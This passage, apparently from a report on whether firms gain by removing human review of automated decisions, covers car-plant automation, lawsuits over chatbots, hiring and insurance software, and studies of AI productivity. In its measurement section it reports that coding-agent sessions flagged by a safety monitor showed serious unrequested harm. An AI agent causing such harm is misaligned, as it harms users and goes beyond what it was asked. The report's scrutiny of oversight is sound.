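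Womack and colleagues estimated that automation explained about a third of the differences in productivity. The most automated plant in their sample, in Europe, had automated 48% of its steps but needed 70% more labour than the most efficient plant, which had automated 34%. They found that badly organised high-tech plants removed assembly workers but added about as many technicians and support staff. Musk's complaint about the cost of maintaining the mat robot is a small example of the same problem.

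*Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie, 1995) examines how 62 plants organised their work. Practices such as teamwork and extensive training were associated with higher productivity and quality mainly when plants combined them with each other and with a production system that kept little spare stock. The practices were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the better results. A well-run company may adopt all of them and also design cars that are easier to build.

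One factory offers a before-and-after comparison. GM closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, and Toyota reopened it two years later in a joint venture with GM called NUMMI. Most of the new workers had worked there under GM. Womack and colleagues put NUMMI at 19 hours and 45 defects per 100 cars, compared with 31 hours and about 130 defects at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI did this without especially advanced machinery. It had, however, chosen which workers to take back, and it was building a Toyota-designed car, so its management methods don't deserve all the credit. (Tesla bought the building in 2010 and made the Model 3 there.)

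### Toyota's stop cord and its craftsmen

Toyota gives every assembly worker the authority to stop production. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that station, the line stops. Staff then look for the cause so the fault doesn't recur.

One worker who pulls the cord to stop the line can idle hundreds of others, but Womack and colleagues observed that Toyota's lines hardly ever stopped, because staff had traced so many faults to their causes and removed them. Where only a senior manager could stop the line, problems with supplies and coordination still halted it constantly, and workers let faulty cars continue and repaired them at the end. No experiment has isolated the effect of the cord. NUMMI introduced it along with teams, training and a new car, and a plant that copied only the cord might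 just get more stoppages.

Toyota also keeps some work manual on purpose. Bloomberg's *'Gods' Make Comeback at Toyota as Humans Steal Jobs From Robots* (2014) describes workers at Toyota's Honsha plant hammering metal into crankshafts by hand, a job machines normally do. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran in charge, argued that people who only feed parts into a machine can't improve it. Toyota had about 100 such manual workspaces in Japan.

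Toyota told Bloomberg that lessons from this work had cut wasted crankshaft material by about 10% and made the production line 96% shorter. The first figure is plausible, but the second is hard to interpret without knowing what equipment Toyota changed. Neither figure comes with a comparison to a line without craftsmen. The idea that manual skill improves machines is reasonable, but these figures are company claims, while the plant studies measured many companies in the same way.

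### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's annual survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Its executives partly credited about 350 veteran engineers, and the story spread as proof that AI had failed to replace people. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, states that Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI.

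Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that giving its design requirements to AI would produce good quality. According to TechSpot, experienced engineers had left without writing down much of what they knew, so that knowledge was missing from the AI's training data.

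Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the loss of expertise from those departures to another cause, a 2019 restructuring meant to make Ford less bureaucratic. Some of the 350 also never left Ford. Bussewitz (2026) describes the group as "hired or promoted" in an Associated Press article on firms that rehire after cutting jobs because of AI.

Ford's press release (2026) lists many other changes. The company put engineering, manufacturing and suppliers' work under one organisation, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and began testing software much earlier. The release mentions that roughly 300 veteran engineers run compulsory weekly design reviews, but it doesn't mention any failure of AI. The Canadian version (Ford, 2026) even lists AI vision systems among the improvements.

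Ford now uses more AI in some areas and has added over 100,000 AI-driven software tests. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose connections and alert an operator, who can correct a fault before the part moves on. The cameras check people's work, and a person decides how to respond to an alert.

The quality ranking is weak evidence of what the engineers achieved. Ford owners reported 41 fewer problems per 100 cars than a year earlier, but the whole industry improved sharply (JD Power (2026)). Ford's largest gain was in infotainment, where software testing probably mattered more than reviews of hardware designs. The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership. Ford issued a record 152 recalls in 2025, according to *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*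 (Wehner and Genovese (2025)). It was on pace for fewer recalls in 2026, though they might affect more vehicles (Motor1 (2026)). Many recalls involve older designs, so recall counts will take years to reflect the new reviews.

The engineers could still be well worth their cost. If each costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million. Chief executive Jim Farley said that lower warranty and recall costs were among the things saving Ford "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". If Ford saves $300 million a year, the engineers need to produce just under a quarter of that to cover their cost. One of them, Samuel Matt, led a team that found a faulty part in the Explorer's tailgate during early testing, when a fix costs far less than a recall.

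### What an office can learn from a car plant

Some of Tesla's trouble came from handling physical objects, such as floppy mats, which are hard for a robot to pick up. An AI that reads invoices doesn't face this problem. Factories that make small, standard products can automate far more than a car plant can. Siemens says machines do about three-quarters of the work at its electronics factory in Amberg, Germany, with roughly 12 defects per million, although it still employs more than a thousand people there.

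Offices also have irregular cases, such as a claim that fits no category. IMD's *Tesla's problem* (2018) argues that people adapt to change far better than AI does. It was about 2018 technology, and current AI agents cope with much more variety than Tesla's robots could. A firm should measure how well its own system handles unusual cases rather than assume people will do better.

Ford's experience applies more directly. An insurer that automates its claims and lays off its claims handlers may have nobody who can explain why the system has started making mistakes. It could copy Toyota's manual workspaces by sending a random 2% of claims to staff who decide them without seeing the system's answer. With 10,000 claims a month and ten minutes per claim, that would take about 33 hours a month, or $800 at $24 an hour. Staff would keep their skills, and the firm could regularly compare their decisions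 with the system's.

Letting staff stop an automated process should be less disruptive in an office than in a car plant, because pausing refunds for an hour delays some customers, while pausing a car line leaves hundreds of people idle. But office errors can be harder to see than a badly fitted car door. A clerk looking at one refund may not notice that the software has paid the same customer six times. A stop button is not much use to office staff unless their screens show running totals and unusual patterns.

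Software is also easier to withdraw than a factory's robots, since a firm can switch it off without building a second line. If the software fails on one document, it can usually still process the others. An AI agent working through a single long task is more like Tesla's assembly line, because one failed step can spoil the whole task unless the agent detects the failure and redoes the step.

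## Legal costs of decisions made without a human

A firm can switch off faulty software quickly, but it may still be liable for decisions the software has already made. Productivity studies leave out this cost, partly because legal cases take years. The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data-protection regulator fined Uber €825 million for automated decisions that began in 2018. In a much smaller case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812 for a chatbot's mistake.

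Most law treats a decision by software as the firm's own. If the software misleads a customer or discriminates against a job applicant, the firm is liable, and human review helps mainly by preventing the mistake. European data-protection law also restricts important decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a firm can break the law even when the software was right.

### Air Canada's chatbot

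Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, Moffatt could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

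In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

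The award was C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. If reading a chatbot conversation takes three minutes at C$30 an hour, each review costs C$1.50. Reviewing every conversation would pay for itself only if it prevented an award like this at least once in about 540 conversations. Testing the chatbot's answers against the airline's written policies would have been much cheaper.

Testing could also have helped Air Canada's defence, since the legal standard was reasonable care and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Employees had a chance to correct the mistake too, when Moffatt sent them a screenshot. One admitted the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

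The small award is a poor guide to larger claims. The tribunal hears only cases worth up to C$5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me*, and its decisions do not bind the courts.

### Shop staff who followed false alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, faced legal action over an automated system even though people acted on its output. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed customers, searched them or called the police.

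Rite Aid staff decided how to respond to each alert from the company's facial recognition system, but had little way of knowing how often the system was wrong. The FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to test the system's accuracy, track false matches or train staff properly. The agency's December 2023 order banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any software built from them.

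The order against Rite Aid included no fine, and the company had already stopped using the system, so the ban cost it little at first. A ban would be much more expensive for a firm that depended on its software. A lender that saves $5 million a year through automation would lose $25 million in savings under a five-year ban, and would also have to pay to rebuild its manual process.

### Job applicants against Workday

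*Mobley v. Workday* will test whether a software supplier is liable when its tools help employers reject applicants. The applicants allege that Workday's AI disadvantages people because of their age, race, sex or disability. Under American law, a selection method can be illegal if it rejects too many people from a protected group without a good business reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

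In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday over its AI hiring tools, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject wider claims that it says could cover millions of people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

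Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants report the same results at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most job applications end in rejection or silence.

The human-review defence could help Workday but leave employers exposed, since it makes their recruiters responsible for the rejections. But it may not help Workday much. In a June 2026 ruling, the court said a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. And if software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, nobody has reviewed the other 480.

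A smaller case gives a rough idea of what Workday might have to pay. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case involved more than 200 applicants, or at most about $1,800 each. At that rate, 15,000 people would receive about $27 million, but Workday could win or face a much larger group. iTutorGroup could have avoided the lawsuit by having someone check the age rule once, without reviewing each application.

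State and city laws add to the risk. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City can impose fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its rules on automated hiring tools.

### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the regulation's examples is automatically refusing an online credit application. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention,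 give their side and contest the decision.

A firm that qualifies for one of these exceptions can therefore limit human review to the people who ask for it. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 of 100,000 applications, and 5% of the refused applicants request a review. At 20 minutes per case and €24 an hour, reviewing those 1,000 cases would cost €8,000, while reviewing all 100,000 applications would cost €800,000.

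Firms can't always avoid the GDPR's Article 22 by having someone else make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders decided whom to accept. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

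The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't do so because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A sensible loan officer will follow a very good score nearly every time, which may look like automation. This gives lenders an incentive to override the score more often to appear independent, which would make their decisions worse. Records of the other evidence the officer considered would be a better defence than a high override rate.

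### When a signature is not enough

Uber required two employees to agree before it permanently blocked a driver for fraud, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. A lower Dutch court accepted this as human involvement, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the appeal court found Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

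Uber's software flagged possible fraud, and employees in Kraków investigated it. Uber could not give examples of employees using a conversation with a blocked driver to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court also found it unclear what qualifications the employees had, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In related rulings involving Uber and its competitor Ola, the court extended the rules on automated decisions to fraud scores and to some software that assigns rides.

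The two courts reached different conclusions about the same two-person check, so a firm can't be sure in advance that its process will pass. Proof matters as much as the number of reviewers. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator said that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Reviewers must also understand the case and consider more than the software's output.

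This kind of review costs far more than a quick approval. At $24 an hour, a 20-minute investigation costs $8, while a ten-second approval costs about 7 cents. A firm that pays only for quick approvals may get no legal protection and correct few errors. An investigation is more likely to protect the firm and correct errors, particularly if the reviewer talks to the person affected and learns something missing from the data.

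The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber could have avoided this cost by handing over the information, without changing how it reviewed drivers.

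### The €825 million fine

The 2026 fine covers decisions Uber made without any human review. From 2018 to 2022, its software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, temporarily or permanently, for low customer ratings. The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, which worked on the case, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

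Uber is appealing the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company calls it disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. The fine is also for telling drivers too little about the automated decisions, and the published summary does not give a separate amount for each violation.

If the fine stands, Uber would have been much better off having people review these cases. A half-hour review at €30 an hour costs €15, so the €825 million fine would pay for 55 million reviews, or about 30,000 a day for five years. Even if the appeal cut the fine by 90%, the remainder would pay for 5.5 million reviews. A large cut is possible, since close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge, according to PPC Land.

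Human review could not solve every problem that Uber faces under Article 22. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (an extract from the summons) describes a collective claim challenging the software that sets drivers' pay and offers them trips. Consultants for the claimants preliminarily estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset lost hourly income, with an average loss of €7,508 a year.

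Reviewing every trip would be impractical for Uber, as it was for Grab. If the claim succeeds, Uber would probably find it cheaper to change its pricing system or seek drivers' consent than to have people approve each fare.

### Health insurers and doctors' signatures

American health insurers face a similar argument over whether doctors really decide claims. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the account and says the system speeds up payment for routine procedures. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed.

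By ProPublica's figures, the doctors spent about 100 hours on those claims. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. At $150 an hour, the difference is about $3.7 million over two months, or $22 million a year. Legal costs would have to approach that amount to change the decision of an insurer that cared only about money.

Families are suing UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long older patients need care after leaving hospital. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

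If those figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate doesn't apply to the rest. But if even 10% of the other denials are wrong, about 1,000 patients bear the loss while the insurer keeps the money. In the formula for the value of review, L is small for the insurer unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

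In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those based on its contracts with patients. In its documents, the company had said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. A firm that promises human review can therefore be liable for leaving it out, even where no statute requires it. Since 2025, a California statute has allowed only qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary.

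### Looser rules in Britain

Britain made automation easier with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, firms no longer need to meet one of the narrow exceptions in Article 22 to automate a significant decision. They must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on or contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

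The Act mostly saves firms the cost of checking decisions in advance. They still need staff who can handle complaints and have the authority to change a decision. A lender that also operates in the EU may save nothing if running two processes costs more than following the stricter rules everywhere.

The EU may loosen its rules, so firms planning their staffing for the next few years can't be sure that today's rules will last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let firms automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to PPC Land, Uber's case would have been analysed differently under that text.

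### Whether the cost changes the decision

The known outcomes vary so much that an average would be meaningless.

| Case | Human involvement | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Air Canada** | Staff saw the mistake after a complaint | C$812 award |
| **iTutorGroup** | Allegedly none | $365,000 settlement |
| **Uber, court case** | Two employees, but no proof of meaningful review | €584,000 for not complying with an order |
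| **Uber, regulator's fine** | None, according to the regulators | €825 million, under appeal |
| **Rite Aid** | Staff responded to each alert | Five-year ban |
| **Workday** | Disputed | No ruling on discrimination |

These amounts exclude lawyers' fees and the cost of managers' time, which can exceed a small award. Fines seem to be rare. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Dutch regulator imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases from 2018 to 2023.

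Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its annual revenue. The same share would be €925,000 for a firm with revenue of €50 million. If that firm had a one-in-1,000 annual chance of such a fine, its expected cost would be €925 a year, too little to pay for a reviewer. At one in 20, it would be about €46,000, enough for a part-time reviewer. A firm that automatically cuts off people's income and has already received complaints should assume a higher risk than one that automates small refunds.

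Insurance may cover less of this cost than firms expect. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. Adding a human reviewer would not restore coverage under that exclusion, because the firm would still be using AI.

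## Why the return to a firm is hard to measure

Nobody has a good estimate of what firms gain by removing human review, partly because some costs appear years later. A researcher studying Uber in 2020 could have counted the wages it saved by blocking drivers automatically, but not the €825 million fine that followed in 2026. Firms also choose which decisions to automate, and they usually change other things at the same time. Large surveys of AI and productivity don't solve these problems, because they don't separate firms that check the AI's work from firms that don't.

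### Firms choose what to automate

In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check, rather than the user, approves each action. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't.

Customers decided for themselves whether to use auto mode, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Suppose heavy users submit 20 changes a month and light users submit 10, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto-mode users are heavy users, but only a fifth of the others are, auto-mode users will average 15 changes a month and the others 12. Auto mode has no effect in this example, yet its users submit 25% more changes.

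Not all users without auto mode were reviewing the agent's actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. At Adobe and Nuro, two of the companies Anthropic describes, engineers still review the finished changes. The 25% figure therefore provides almost no evidence about what happens when nobody reviews the final work.

Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions has a similar weakness. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions, but Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. If the system flags auto-mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, such harm could be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

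When researchers adjust for the differences between firms that they have data on, the gain sometimes disappears. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Calvino and Fontanelli in which, after such an adjustment, firms that developed their own AI still had higher productivity but firms that bought it did not.

### Several changes at once

Castellacci also describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant and gave it access to the firm's records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. But KPMG had also worked out which of three million documents the assistant should use, so not all of the gain came from the software, and other firms could buy it and gain much less.

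The same problem arises when a firm installs better software and drops human review in the same month. Suppose the old software got 4% of decisions wrong and reviewers caught half of the errors, so 2% reached customers. The new software gets 1% wrong and nobody checks it. Errors reaching customers have halved and the wage bill is lower, so removing review looks like a success. But if the reviewers had stayed and still caught half, only 0.5% would have reached customers. The firm needs to know whether avoiding the other 0.5% is worth the reviewers' wages, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't show.

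Job cuts make the return to automation harder to measure. A firm that lays off its reviewers often cuts other staff too, and may credit the whole saving to automation.

### Errors that nobody records

When a firm stops checking decisions, it also loses its best way of finding errors. Suppose a machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. Reviewers would find 100 of them, and customers complain about a fifth of the errors that get through. The firm then knows of 120 errors with review and 40 without it. Removing review cuts the errors it records by two-thirds but doubles the number that reach customers, from 100 to 200.

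Some errors never cost the firm anything, such as a wrongly refused insurance claim that the customer doesn't appeal. Some costs appear only after the study has ended. Zalando's experiments with blocking human overrides lasted about two weeks, too short to see whether customers come back next season.

### A loss that most studies would miss

Rare large losses are the hardest to measure. In an invented example, dropping human review saves a firm $1 million a year but creates a 3% chance each year of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $1.5 million a year, so dropping review costs the firm an average of $500,000 a year.

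Suppose a researcher follows 30 such firms for one year. If the firms' losses are independent, the chance that none of them has a loss is 0.97^30, or about 40%.

| Large losses among the 30 firms | Chance | Average result per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 40% | +$1 million |
| **One** | 37% | −$0.67 million |
| **Two** | 17% | −$2.33 million |
| **Three or more** | 6% | −$4 million or worse |

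The most likely single outcome is a study that finds a clear gain. The result would look very reliable, because all 30 firms would have gained the same amount. None of the possible results matches the true average of −$0.5 million.

The firms' managers would have trouble seeing the danger too. Any one firm has a 74% chance of going ten years without a large loss, and if it does, its managers will probably believe that dropping review was a good decision.

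In this example, dropping review pays if the yearly chance of a loss is below 2%. To estimate a 3% chance to within one percentage point, a researcher would need about 1,100 firm-years of data, such as 110 firms followed for ten years. Even that may not be enough if many of the firms use the same software, because one fault could hit them all. In the extreme case where all 30 firms share every fault, a one-year study has a 97% chance of recording no loss.

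Surveys can also miss firms that have suffered a large loss. Knight Capital merged with a rival less than a year after its trading failure, and Zillow closed its home-buying business, so a later survey of firms that automate these decisions would include neither.

### Developers who felt faster

Staff estimates of how much time they save are easy to collect but can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

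The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. After the trial, the programmers still believed AI had cut the time by 20%.

The 19% figure also comes from times the programmers reported, but they reported them task by task. A firm that wants to know how much time review takes should have its staff report their times the same way, rather than ask them for a general impression at the end of the year.

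The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now. METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for those who had not. Both margins of error include the possibility of no effect.

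METR thinks the true savings from AI were probably larger than it measured. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did join held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A trial of human review could have the same problem if staff who dislike waiting for approval keep their most urgent work out of it.

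METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart that hardly matters to the project. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

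METR's newest design gives everyone the same task, so nobody can hold work back. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures only the gain from a better model on one task.

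None of these trials tested removing review, but their lesson about self-reports probably applies there too. Staff will notice at once that they no longer wait for approval, but they may never hear about the errors that got through.

Counting output can overstate the gain. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may write longer code that does the same job, or people may split one change into several. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software. They put more apps in app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

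### What firms and journalists publish

Companies usually decide what outsiders learn about their automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still can't check the conclusions.

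The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, even though AI's effects on productivity aren't clear in national data.

Journalists have more reason to report failures, as they did when some firms brought back customer-service staff. But a firm that saved 2% and had a few minor complaints is unlikely to issue a press release or appear in the news. Most firms may be like that, so published cases can misrepresent the typical firm even if they include as many successes as failures.

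### Surveys of whole firms

Surveys that try to include a representative range of firms avoid much of this bias. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

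The survey ended in January 2026, so it provides little evidence about the newest AI agents. Its measure of productivity is also too broad to detect the effect of removing human review. If a firm with 500 employees removes all five of its reviewers and sales stay the same, sales per employee rise by about 1%. An executive could easily miss that gain in a year when sales rose or fell by 5% for other reasons.

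Company accounts show a similar result. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee among large American companies, but makes no causal claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

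In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys about AI chatbots to official records of pay and working hours. They compared changes over time among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those among non-adopters. Workers reported productivity benefits, but the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, with small margins of error.

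Data on pay and hours can miss changes in a firm's profit. If a chatbot saves an employee an hour a week and the employee spends that hour on other useful work, the firm gains but the records stay the same. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, employers also gave staff new tasks, including overseeing AI. Some workplaces therefore added human review when they adopted AI, so comparing adopters with other workplaces can't show the effect of removing human review.

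One European Central Bank survey did ask about something close to review. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* reports that 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work. Those who didn't most often cited the extra time spent on review. This is evidence that review takes time, but doesn't show how many errors people caught or what those errors would have cost.

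Better survey questions could fix part of the problem. Of the 44 firm-level studies that Castellacci reviewed, only four record what firms use AI for, and only one compares the effects of different uses. A bank may let software approve card payments without human review but have staff check every mortgage. If a survey only asks whether the bank uses AI, the answer doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements.

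### Gains that come after reorganisation

The gains from automation may grow even if they have been small so far. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms benefit from a major new technology only after they have retrained staff and redesigned their work. This takes time and money, but official statistics don't count most of the results as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than it should, and rises later when the new ways of working start to produce benefits.

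A firm that removes review may follow the same path. If it spends $2 million in the first year on automatic limits, better monitoring and new procedures, and saves $1 million a year in wages, a one-year study would show a $1 million loss, but the firm would be $3 million ahead after five years. A short study can therefore make automation look worse than it is, while in the rare-loss example it would often make automation look better than it is.

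*Position* (2026), a paper on why adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity, also emphasises skilled workers, organisational processes and data. A firm can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. The argument becomes testable if the firm says beforehand how large the gain should be and when it should appear. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues made such a forecast, and researchers can check it in 2029.

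### An experiment that would isolate review

A firm could measure the return on human review by keeping the same software for every case and randomly assigning each case to full, selective or no review. Zalando came close to this when it randomly blocked managers' overrides, but its trials were too short to measure the return.

If the firm uses what reviewers find to improve its software, the unreviewed cases benefit too, and a trial comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases will understate the value of review. The firm could delay such improvements until the trial ends, except fixes for serious faults, or record how much each one was worth. It should also analyze every case in its original group, even if an employee breaks the rules and checks a case assigned to no review. Otherwise, the most worrying cases would move into the reviewed group and distort the comparison.

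The firm would then need to look for errors equally hard in every group. It could have auditors examine a random sample of past decisions from each group, without telling them which had been reviewed. It should track decisions for as long as they can cost money, which may be months for a card payment and years for a loan. The full cost includes refunds, repairs, lost customers, legal fees, managers' time and losses from good decisions that reviewers changed for the worse.

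Even a well-designed trial needs many cases. In the invented example that introduced the formula for the value of review, the firm gained 32 cents per decision checked. Measuring that gain to within 32 cents either way would take about 180,000 decisions in each group, even if every machine error cost exactly $400. A small firm may never make that many decisions, but it could run the trial together with other firms that use the same software.

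A trial that compares reviewed with unreviewed decisions can't divide some costs between the two groups. A regulator that bans a firm's software bans it for every case, and a scandal over unreviewed decisions can drive away customers whose own cases had a reviewer. One firm's trial would also probably end without a rare large loss. Insurers or trade associations could estimate these costs separately by collecting records of losses and near misses from many firms, along with the number of decisions each firm made and how it reviewed them.
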